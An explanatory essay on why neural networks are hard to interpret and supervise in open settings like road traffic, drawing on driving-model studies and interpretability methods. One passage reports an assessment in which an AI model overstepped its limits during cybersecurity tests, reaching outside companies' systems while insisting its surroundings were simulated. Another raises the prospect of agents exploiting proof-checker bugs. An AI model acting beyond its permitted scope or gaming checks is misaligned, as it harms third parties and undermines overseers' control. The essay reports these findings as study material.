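# Why deep learning systems are hard to interpret, question and supervise in open environments such as road traffic and war

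## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect examples of the behaviour they want, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula, until its outputs match the examples. Such networks recognise speech, play board games, write text and steer cars. Because nobody wrote the rules, people can't look them up when a network does something odd. A common claim is that this matters little where a task is closed and people can check the results, but a great deal on a public road or a battlefield, where the possible situations are endless.

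The difficulty is about as old as driving by neural network. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a computer to steer a military Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while a camera recorded the road, and a small network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) learned to match each image with his steering. He recalled in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) that the network steered well until the Humvee reached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel.

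Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), traced the fault to the network's reliance on roadside grass. He had trained the network on two miles of divided highway with a continuous grass median on the left. In the coarse camera image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner that grew as the vehicle drifted left. Because the triangle's size was a good guide to how sharply to turn right, training put large weights on the pixels in that corner and little weight on most of the centre and bottom of the picture. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. When Pomerleau tested the network on 32 images with a guardrail in that corner, its steering error more than doubled.

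Adding random speckle to the training images, a standard remedy, made the steering worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. Pomerleau argued that longer training would not have helped much either. Bridges are rare, so a network can reduce its total error by using the grass in the many ordinary images, even if its error is large on the few images without grass. He then targeted the network's reliance on grass. In three out of every four presentations of a training image, his software recoloured a patch of the picture or inserted a new one, usually near the upper corners. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles without intervention, until the road changed width. The earlier network had managed about four miles.

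One of the central claims of Pomerleau's thesis is that neural networks "are not just black boxes". But even in a network this small, he found strong weights along one edge of the image that he called puzzling, and he acknowledged that reading diagrams of the weights by eye gives only a rough explanation.

### Where the rules are

ALVINN's highway network had 960 inputs, one for each cell of a 30-by-32 image, then four units in a middle layer, then 30 outputs that stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve that keeps the result within limits. For a unit in the middle layer:

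h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀ + b)

Here the x's are pixel brightnesses, the w's are weights, b is one more adjustable number and f is the curve. In *ALVINN*, a lecture on the thesis, Waibel counts 961 × 4 weights into the middle layer and 5 × 30 out of it, or 3,994 in all.

Training sets these numbers. The weights start out more or less random. The program runs an image through the network, compares the output with what the human driver did and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, a calculation called back-propagation. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

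new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

where E is the error and η sets the size of the step. ALVINN went through about a hundred rounds of this in four minutes of driving. At no point did anyone enter an instruction about lanes or grass. A rule like "turn right when the dark triangle grows" existed in the finished network only as a pattern across thousands of weights, and Pomerleau had to reconstruct it afterwards.

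The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, contrasts neural networks with ordinary code, where a programmer gives a quantity a name such as "last_character_typed". A quantity inside a network is identified only by its position, such as node i in layer j. Networks have also grown much larger since ALVINN. In PilotNet, an experimental driving system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, a single layer of connections, from 10,240 values to 256, contains about 2.6 million weights.

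### Modular and end-to-end driving

How much of a driving decision people can inspect also depends on how engineers have divided up the work. In a modular system, a perception module finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path. The modules may themselves be neural networks, but they exchange information in a form that engineers designed and can read, such as "cyclist, twelve metres ahead, moving left". After a collision, engineers can check whether the perception module missed the cyclist, or detected the cyclist but the planning module chose a bad path.

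An end-to-end driving model has no such interfaces between modules. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a single network that takes in pixels from one forward-facing camera and outputs a trajectory of 100 points, a metre apart, for the car to follow. They left out internal modules because they had observed that interfaces designed by people can lose information that a later stage needs. They did build a display that highlights the parts of the image that most influence the path, such as the edge between grass and pavement on an unmarked road.

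One fault was hard to find because PilotNet was not divided into separate modules. The team tested new versions in a simulator made from real video, which it warped to show what the camera would have recorded from elsewhere in the lane. In mid-2019, scores in the simulator kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. The team found a clue by accident when some recordings of lane changes slipped into the tests and networks trained only to stay in lane followed them perfectly. The warping distorted upright objects such as lampposts, and the networks were using these distortions, some of them invisible to people, to find the original car's path. To confirm this, the engineers recorded the same New Jersey parkway twice, once keeping near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and measured how far the simulated car drifted with each recording. On their scale, 0% meant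 no dependence on the recording and 100% meant that the simulated car fully copied the human driver's offset. Affected networks often scored above 50%. Retraining them to aim for the centre of the lane instead of the human driver's path brought the figure below 5%. As with the grass 28 years earlier, the networks had relied on an unintended cue, and this time the engineers found it by experimenting on the car's behaviour.

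A newer design, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in images and text and produces written reasoning along with an action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo project includes one, and the University of Leicester describes its "intermediate reasoning traces" as steps that reflect how the system reached a decision. It is an open question, for any model that produces written reasoning, whether the text reflects the computation behind the action.

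### Closed and open domains

A closed domain is a task whose possible situations and correct results people can specify or check. Go has too many positions to list, but its rules generate all of them and determine who has won. A formal proof is closed in a stricter sense, since a computer can check every line however the proof was found. An open domain is a setting whose possible situations nobody can specify in advance, and in which other agents act freely. Drivers in London share the road with cyclists, delivery vans and police officers, any of whom may do something never recorded before. In TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* (June 2026), Ian Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, cites two recent cases from the city, an automated car that drove into a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden and reports of repeated turns into a no-through road in Shoreditch.

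Openness comes in degrees, and a fenced course is not necessarily a closed environment. For the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, Bojarski and colleagues trained PilotNet on recordings from the course where it would perform. They set up the demonstration during a rainy spell. The driving got worse when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lane when new fencing and banners went up around the track. Retraining on the spot with fresh recordings fixed both problems. The road was the same, but its appearance, which was the network's input, had changed. Researchers call such a difference between the conditions of training and use distribution shift.

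### Three abilities that people run together

Complaints about "black boxes" usually mix the difficulties of interpreting, questioning and supervising a system. Interpreting a network means working out from its internals what produced its output. Questioning a system means asking why it acted, or what it would have done in different circumstances, and getting an answer that reflects its actual computation. Supervising a system means noticing a wrong decision and correcting it before it does harm.

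Pomerleau's experience at the bridge shows how the three terms differ. When the Humvee swerved, he could supervise the network, because he saw the swerve and took the wheel. He could not question it, because its only outputs were steering directions. He could not interpret it at that moment either; that took later work in the laboratory. Supervision was enough to prevent a crash, but he could not learn from it whether the same thing would happen at the next bridge.

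But the abilities affect one another. Tomov (2026), an engineer at the driverless-car company Motional, describes a car that brakes hard on a clear road in perfect weather. The car may have detected a hazard that the driver missed, or it may have malfunctioned. The driver can correct it by pressing the accelerator, but that would be a mistake if there really was a hazard. A person who cannot question the system may not know which decisions need correcting.

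### The argument

Laid out step by step, the case against trusting such systems in open settings runs as follows.

1. A neural network learns its behaviour from data. Nobody specifies that behaviour in advance.
2. Nobody can sample an open domain completely or write a complete specification for it, so some situations will fall outside whatever the network learned from.
3. People cannot read the reasons for a decision off the network's internals, and the system does not report them reliably.
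4. People therefore cannot recognise and correct its errors in time.
5. Where errors can kill or do other grave harm, people should therefore limit the use of such systems.

The steps of the argument depend on assumptions that the short form leaves out. Unfamiliar situations lead to errors only if networks handle them badly, and only experiments can show how badly they do. The inference that people cannot correct errors they cannot explain is weaker than it looks, since Pomerleau corrected an error whose cause he did not know. It is strongest when an error looks like sensible behaviour until it is too late, or when there is hardly any time to react; Pomerleau noted that a vehicle travelling at 50 miles per hour covers nearly 75 feet every second. The last step also requires comparing the machine with the alternative, because if human drivers crash more often than the machine does, limiting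 the machine also leads to deaths.

The same layout shows why closed domains largely avoid these problems. A Go program's reasoning may be as obscure as any driving network's, but the rules determine who wins, and a bad move injures no one. A proof checker rejects a faulty step whatever produced it. In both cases, people can judge the result without knowing the system's reasons.

### Who has argued it

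Marcus supplied much of the argument in 2018. He wrote that deep learning excels at "closed-end classification problems", in which a system sorts inputs into a limited set of categories, data is plentiful and the test cases closely resemble the training cases. It does less well when the space of examples is "broad and filled with novelty". His simplest illustration was an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks correctly reproduced some even numbers that were not in the training data but failed on all the odd ones, answering 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 as the last digit.

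Marcus was more cautious about opacity than many who cite him. He wrote that how much it matters in the long run "remains unclear", and that it might not matter at all if systems are robust and self-contained enough. He saw it as a liability in uses such as medical diagnosis, where people may want to understand a decision, and he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. Parts of the paper are now out of date. Marcus doubted that deep learning had much to offer on common-sense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but today's language models answer them easily.

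In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a commentary on Marcus, Tsimenidis (2020) argues that because real-world systems are open-ended, more training data only widens the range within which a network fills gaps between known cases, and never covers every case that can arise. Tsimenidis accepts the use of black boxes for film recommendations, but not for terrorism detection or forensic work.

The press had taken up the subject by 2016, after a Tesla on its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a truck in Florida that the system had failed to detect, killing the driver. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, Karl Iagnemma, the founder of a driverless-taxi start-up, called the output of an end-to-end driving network "a fairly inscrutable function" that would be hard to interrogate. A few months later, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi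 had the opposite reaction in Scientific American, pointing out that people trust their own brains all the time with no idea how they work.

Horrocks made a recent version of the claim in an article of June 2026, but drew a different conclusion. He accepts that automated vehicles already perceive the road well, but argues that their makers cannot show why a car did what it did in an ambiguous situation, such as a temporary road layout or conflicting signals. He argues that they will need to do so as legal liability moves from the driver to the manufacturer, and he expects progress towards higher levels of autonomy to stall until they can. He proposes keeping the networks for perception and adding a layer of explicit rules that checks their decisions against traffic law. He has a stake in that remedy. According to Oriel College, he co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, a rule-based AI company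 that Samsung has bought. Computer Weekly reported in May 2026 that the company was developing an "explainable" service to help prove that automated vehicles comply with road safety rules. His stake is a reason to scrutinise the remedy more than his account of the problem, which people with no commercial interest had given years earlier.

### The case for learned systems

Bojarski and colleagues accept most of the description but reject the conclusions critics draw from it. They agree that people usually cannot fully understand how a large network produces its output, but they attribute the complexity to the task. People cannot put into words how they recognise an object, and engineers spent decades trying to write the rules by hand with only limited success. An explainable system of if-then rules is therefore no real alternative, they argue, if it cannot drive. They hold that high performance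 "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability".

Their examples come from roads near their New Jersey office. They suggest that a rule-based system could manage a highway bridge with clear markings but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where repeated patching has left a confusion of lines. It is also hard to see what rules anyone would write for a road under snow, yet PilotNet drove on one creditably. This makes the openness of the road, which critics hold against deep learning, an argument in its favour. If nobody can list the situations in advance, nobody can write rules for them, whereas a system that generalises from examples, however obscurely, has some basis for acting in a case its designers never thought of.

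PilotNet also improved quickly. Early versions steered for about 10 km on average before a person had to take over. By mid-2020 the best version averaged about 500 km on highways, using a single camera and no maps, radar or lidar (laser ranging). On a round trip of about 1,300 km from New Jersey to North Carolina, which included heavy rain and night driving, a person had to intervene once on the highway. These figures exclude places where highways split or merge, and a safety driver was ready to take control in every road test. The team proposed using PilotNet alongside other sensors, maps and systems that could catch what it missed.

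## Why does success in closed domains not carry over to open ones?

A network's test score is a good guide to its behaviour in use only if the test resembles the conditions of use. In Go this is easy to arrange, because the rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself. On the road, a good score can mislead because of what researchers call distribution shift, shortcut learning, underspecification and feedback. These problems overlap, and a single failure may involve all four.

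### Distribution shift

Training looks for weights that make the average error over the training examples small:

average error = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N

Here E₁ is the error on the first example and N is the number of examples. A situation missing from the examples adds nothing to the sum, so training does not push the network to handle it well. Engineers assume that the situations a network meets in use will come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. Azfar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception*, note that real conditions often break this assumption. A network can handle rare situations badly even when they are in the data, for the reason Pomerleau gave about bridges. In one driving dataset in the review, only 1% of the examples were cyclists. Giving rare classes extra weight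 improved results there, but it does not help with a situation nobody recorded.

On a real road many conditions change at once, so the effect of any one is hard to measure. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each pair has an original route and a changed one, with the same location and traffic but one difference, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. They ran seven learned driving models on every pair. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes. TransFuser++, the best of the seven on those routes, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

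The scores of the four strongest models fell much further when a change called for behaviour that the training data rarely showed, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or staying behind people walking in the lane. A combined driving score dropped by about 54% in these situations, compared with about 7% when an unfamiliar object called for ordinary slowing or stopping. None of the four could handle a large wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road.

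One of the four, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so faulty detection cannot explain its failures. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. They concluded that the models react to familiar markers of an obstacle and do not work out whether the road ahead is free. A rule-based program with the same information lost less than 2% on the changed routes. However, the team had extended it to handle these scenarios, so its result mainly confirms that the scenarios could be solved. The team also limits its claims to the simulator, which is only roughly realistic.

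### Shortcut learning

PlanT's cones, like the grass beside Pomerleau's highway, are a shortcut: a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. A shortcut is hard to notice if it works in the test as well. This happened with nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives that became a standard test for end-to-end driving models. The model receives camera images along with the car's own speed and movement, and plans a trajectory for the next three seconds. The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions p and the positions q that the human driver actually reached:

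ADE = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p_T − q_T|) / T

Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test the plan does steer a car, usually a simulated one, and the model has to deal with the results. (Neither term has anything to do with open and closed domains.)

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) presented a small network that planned without camera or lidar input, using figures such as the car's past path and speed. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems that perceived the road, although those systems did better on predicted collisions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, then removed the past path too, leaving only speed, acceleration, heading and the navigation command. Their network's average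 error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two leading systems that also used cameras. This was largely because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always right.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a full system used its cameras. When they fed VAD blank images, its perception of the road broke down completely, but its planned trajectories hardly changed. When they set the car's reported speed to 100 metres per second, the trajectories became wildly impractical. The model itself was therefore relying on the shortcut that the test allowed. Measuring kerb collisions revealed some of the danger that the distance score had hidden. The camera-free network's planned path ran into a kerb 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for UniAD.

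Closed-loop driving revealed much more about the camera-free network of 2023, which succeeded on only 1% of routes in *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator benchmark that reproduces real traffic. The network also had the largest error in the benchmark's open-loop test, which contains more varied driving than nuScenes. Tests on recorded driving can therefore still be informative if the scenes are hard enough.

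Newer tests try to prevent this shortcut, with mixed success. NAVSIM leaves out the easiest scenes and scores collisions, progress and comfort over a four-second simulation. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a model's camera input with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same spot. The model then had information about the road layout but not about the current traffic or the colour of the lights. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The car's recorded speed and acceleration often revealed the right action, because they showed that the human driver had already begun to brake. The model also drove more cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with longer routes that start from a standstill, replacing the cameras with memories cut the success rate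 from 30.5% to 9.5%.

The NAVSIM result shows that a model can earn a high score without data on the traffic, but not that models with cameras ignore the images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that the earlier findings also leave open whether the visual evidence is missing from a model's internals or is present but has no effect on the action.

### Underspecification

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data equally well. On a highway with an unbroken grass median, "keep a fixed distance from the grass" and "stay between the lane markings" produce the same steering, so a network trained on recordings from that highway could learn either rule. Which one it learns may depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. Testing it on more recordings from the same highway cannot reveal which rule it learned.

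Azfar and colleagues summarise experiments on this effect in image recognition. Larger models and more training data raised benchmark scores, but performance on images with realistic distortions was poor and varied greatly with the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. Two models with the same design, the same training data and nearly the same benchmark score may therefore fail on different inputs.

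*Fail2Drive* contains a similar example from driving, though a looser one because the two models differ in design as well as in weights. SimLingo uses a vision-language model and a single front camera, while TransFuser++ combines cameras with lidar. Their success rates were 79.3% and 78.5% on familiar routes, but 55.0% and 61.1% on changed ones. They also had different weak points. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site reduced TransFuser++'s score there from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's from 76 to 56. Textures such as snow or stickers on stop signs made no difference to TransFuser++, but raised the share of scenarios in which SimLingo stopped incorrectly from 6% to 33%. An engineer who had seen only the results from familiar routes would have had no reason to prefer either model and no way to tell where each would fail. Two Go programs with equal records may also have different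 weaknesses, but these are easy to find by playing more games.

### Feedback

A driving network's steering affects what its camera records next, whereas a program that labels photographs has no influence on the next photograph. Wulfmeier (2018), in *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots*, explains why this is a problem for networks that imitate human drivers. The recordings they learn from mostly show a car close to the correct path. A small steering error takes the car slightly off that path, into situations where the network's training included fewer examples, so its next error is likely to be larger and take the car further off.

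Some invented numbers show how quickly this can grow. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step drive. If errors have no after-effects, the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. Now suppose that the first error takes the car into unfamiliar territory and every later step is bad too. For a small error chance ε and a drive of T steps, the expected number of bad steps is then about

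ε × T² / 2

which comes to about 5, or fifty times as many. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples it. This is the worst case. PilotNet could hardly have averaged 500 km between interventions on highways if it had never recovered from small errors.

Engineers can train a network to recover from its mistakes. Wulfmeier describes a lane-keeping project that used extra cameras on the sides of the vehicle to produce off-centre views, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back to the centre. Another method, DAgger, lets the network act and has an expert supply the right action for the situations it gets into. This takes more of the expert's time and covers only the situations that come up during training.

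A small experiment by Löwens and colleagues isolates the effect of feedback. They compared the planner that drove from memory with the one that used cameras in RealEngine, a realistic simulator. On 14 recorded scenes, the memory planner scored 87.1 and the camera planner 86.6 in open-loop tests. When the plans moved the car, they scored 72.3 and 88.2. After the first step, the memory planner no longer had the human driver's speed and braking to copy. In 21 safety tests with added road users, it scored 28.1 and the camera planner 53.8. Length alone does not make a test demanding. On another simulator, with episodes of up to 56 seconds on mostly straight routes, the scores were closer, at 32.2 and 36.4.

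Other people also react to what the system does. If a car hesitates at a junction, other drivers may go first, but in a test that replays recorded traffic, the other vehicles follow the same paths whatever the tested car does. In war, some of the people reacting to the system are trying to deceive it.

### How often something new turns up

More data weakens all four effects, because a new recording can fill a gap or break up a misleading association. There is a simple way to estimate how much is still missing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. Sort all the scenes recorded so far into types and count the types that have turned up exactly once. If N₁ is that count and N is the number of scenes, then

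chance that the next scene is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, suppose that a scene picked at random from the N recorded ones had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other recorded scene shared its type, which is true of N₁ of the N scenes. If the next scene comes from the same source, its chance of being new should be about N₁/N.

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000,000 scenes, and 400 types of scene appear exactly once (these numbers are invented). The estimated chance that the next scene is of an unseen type is 400 / 1,000,000, or 0.04%. Over the next 10 million scenes, the company should expect about 4,000 whose types were missing from the original million, though some of those scenes will share a type. The estimate depends on how finely people divide scenes into types, and a new city or an unusual winter could raise it. It doesn't measure danger, since many new scenes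 require only slowing down. But it stays above zero as long as one-off types keep appearing, and Gerstenecker and colleagues likewise concede that testing can never fully deal with rare scenarios.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare events such as a cyclist losing control, animals on the road or a route closed by construction (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. That is the share of rare scenes, not of new ones, and a search of this kind mostly finds the types of events that somebody thought to look for. Waymo published a dataset of 4,021 driving segments drawn from such material.

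The dataset also has its own way of scoring, because ADE works badly in unusual scenes. Imagine a box in the road that the human driver passes two metres to the left. A model that passes it two metres to the right is four metres from the recorded path, while one that drives straight into the box is only two metres away and gets the better score. Xu and colleagues therefore had trained raters mark three possible trajectories for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's plan earns

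s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the raters' mark for one of these trajectories and d is the plan's distance from it as a multiple of a permitted distance. At 40 km/h and above, the permitted distance five seconds ahead is 1.8 metres sideways or 7.2 metres lengthwise. The plan receives the best of its three results, averaged over two moments and never less than 4.

In Waymo's 2025 challenge, the methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99, and the raters treated 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. These averages are hard to interpret because a plan that turns right where all three rated trajectories turn left still receives 4 points. An average of 7.99 is therefore compatible with outright failure in up to a third of the scenes. The score is also open-loop, meaning that the plans were not carried out and the models were not tested on the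 situations those plans would have led to. WayNet's average displacement error (ADE) of 2.8 metres was among the best submitted, but the raters' marks placed it below most of the other entries.

### Narrow or general, checkable or uncheckable

Go looks worse than driving by the Good–Turing measure, since almost every position after the opening is one nobody has recorded. Novelty does little harm in Go because people can still check the result. This suggests that narrowness does not make a task safe to leave to a network that people cannot interpret.

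General models have made it hard to defend the older view that deep learning does well only on narrow problems. The same model may now write software, answer questions about law and do research mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to interpret the network to trust the result.

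Most of the checking took about a day. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled successfully. Human judgement mattered most in checking that the theorem was stated correctly, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would not have proved the hypothesis. The statement was already in Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had examined it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

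Proof checkers can contain bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding these bugs during 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unasked. He built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

This is possible in mathematics because people can define success exactly, a computer can check an answer regardless of how it was produced, and waiting for the check does no harm. In September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result on fluid flow because the Lean check had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A car approaching a blocked road cannot wait a day before it acts. There is also no agreed definition of good driving for every situation,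 which is why Waymo had to ask people for ratings.

Whether a task's results can be checked therefore explains more than whether the task is narrow or general. PilotNet did little more than follow a road, which is about as narrow as driving tasks get, and it still failed on its demonstration course when the sun came out. A general model can produce a proof that mathematicians safely accept, but generality does not remove the problem in open domains. SimLingo builds on a vision-language model with broad prior training, yet its success rate in *Fail2Drive* fell by 30.6% in relative terms, more than the average. Broad knowledge does seem to help somewhat. The best entry that Xu and colleagues describe was built on a general language model, though its developers had also trained it directly on the raters' scores.

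Even where a task has a checkable goal, the check may not cover everything that matters. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, a goal that was easy to check. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed single pieces of this evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the task history, the copies were much more likely to identify the evidence as coming from a real system. The model could recognise the evidence but discounted it during the task.

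Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. In a separate British government test that deliberately allowed internet access, the same model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company has since added tests modelled on its own four incidents. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures outside a simulation and expects its tests to still have other gaps.

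## Can a network's reasons be read from its internals?

Tests and simulators cover only the situations somebody thought to include. If engineers could read a network's internals, they might find a fault before any test revealed it. For example, anyone who knew that a network steered by the grass would expect trouble at a bridge. Pomerleau tried this in 1992 with diagrams of the weights in ALVINN, whose middle layer had four units. Researchers now try it on networks with millions or billions of weights, and call the work mechanistic interpretability.

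### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

Each unit, or neuron, in a layer produces one number at a time, and together these numbers make up the layer's activity. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher may not find one neuron for cyclists and another for red lights. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), this happens in networks that control robots because they represent far more quantities than a layer has neurons. Each neuron therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity spreads over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

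A layer with only two neurons is enough to see how it works. Suppose the network has to keep track of a red light, a cyclist and a stop sign. It can give each of them a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

red light = (1, 0)

cyclist = (−0.5, 0.87)

stop sign = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now responds to all three, so its value alone has no clear meaning. A later layer can still detect which one is present by multiplying the activity by each direction, number by number, and adding up the products. If there is only a cyclist, the result is 1 for the cyclist and −0.5 for the other two, and the network can set negative results to zero. This works less well when several things are present at once. With a red light and a cyclist, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition works best for things that seldom appear together, but many things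 appear together at a busy junction.

### Heat maps

A heat map leaves the neurons aside and colours the camera image by importance. In a common version, the importance of a pixel is the amount by which the output would change if that pixel changed slightly:

importance of pixel i = |∂output / ∂xᵢ|

The display that Bojarski and colleagues built for PilotNet was another kind of heat map. These maps can reveal a crude mistake, such as steering by a patch of sky, but they don't show why a highlighted area matters to the network. If the map highlights the car in front, the network may be responding to the car's distance, its brake lights or the fact that cars tend to queue at junctions.

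A convincing map may not depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. Some popular methods passed, but others produced nearly the same picture, because they mostly traced the outlines of objects in the image. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) treats this result as a warning for the whole field and rejects any claim that rests on visual appeal without a randomisation check.

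In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) describe further problems from their work on driving models. A network may represent something with no location, such as lighting or weather, or it may be responding to the car's speed rather than to the image. In one of their models, the design of the image-processing layers tended to produce high values in the middle of the map, which could hide the real signal.

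A more direct method is to remove an object from the picture and see whether the plan changes. In *What Do They See?* (2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues did this with Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model. In 210 street scenes from nuScenes, they erased one object at a time, filled the gap with realistic background and measured how far the planned trajectory moved on average. Removing a red light shifted it by 0.76 metres and removing a green one by 0.23, as one would hope.

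The results for individual scenes were much less stable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, only about 40% of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three. In one scene, the top-ranked object was labelled a tennis racket. Some of this is probably chance, because the model samples its trajectories at random. The model also wasn't working under normal conditions, since it received only a single still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked out. But an engineer using this method to find which object caused a particular swerve could easily get a different answer from each run.

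### Sparse autoencoders

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network on the activity of the first. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activity as a short list of active features, each with its own direction. If x is the activity of a layer, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx))

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

W is a table of weights that gives each of the m features a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The second line rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions d of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength z. Training adjusts W and the directions to make the error |x − x̂|² small over many examples.

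The SAE learns its features without labels. If only a few features can be active at a time, the most efficient way to rebuild the activity should be to give each quantity its own feature. In the two-neuron example, the SAE would then recover the three directions for red light, cyclist and stop sign.

The features come without names. To label one, researchers find the scenes in which it is most active and see what those scenes have in common. They can also group features that tend to be active together, draw a heat map for one feature, or change the input and watch how the feature responds.

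A feature that is active at red lights may still have no effect on the driving, so researchers also need to intervene. They switch a feature off by setting its z to zero, or amplify it:

new zᵢ = max(0, zᵢ + α × sᵢ)

Here sᵢ reflects the feature's usual strength and α sets the size of the edit. The SAE turns the edited list back into layer activity, and the rest of the driving network runs unchanged. If the trajectory changes, the feature affects it.

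### Features in a small driving model

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a compact driving model and examined it with SAEs. The model takes one front-camera image, the car's movements over the past four seconds and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 trajectories for the next five seconds, estimates the error of each and picks the one with the lowest estimate. The team trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's collection of rare scenes. They then trained an SAE with 384 features, 24 active at a time, on the 384 numbers the model computes just before it proposes trajectories.

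Grouping features that were active in the same scenes produced four groups. One was most active when the car was stationary or driving slowly straight ahead, one during fast straight driving, one during left turns, and one during right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the instruction with 98.3% accuracy.

However, the instruction was one of the model's inputs. The result is a useful check that an SAE can recover something known to be there, but it reveals little about how the model interprets the road. Most of the scenes were also straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These average to 98.3% only if roughly 80 to 90% of the scenes were straight, so guessing "straight" every time would have been right that often.

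Gagvani and colleagues knew that earlier driving models had scored well while barely using their cameras, so they tested how much the features depended on the image. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three instructions and with two driving histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second. They then split the variation in the features by its source:

| Source of variation | Share |
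|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with instruction, history or both | 18.5% |
| Instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Driving history alone | 24.0% |
| Instruction and history in combination | 16.9% |

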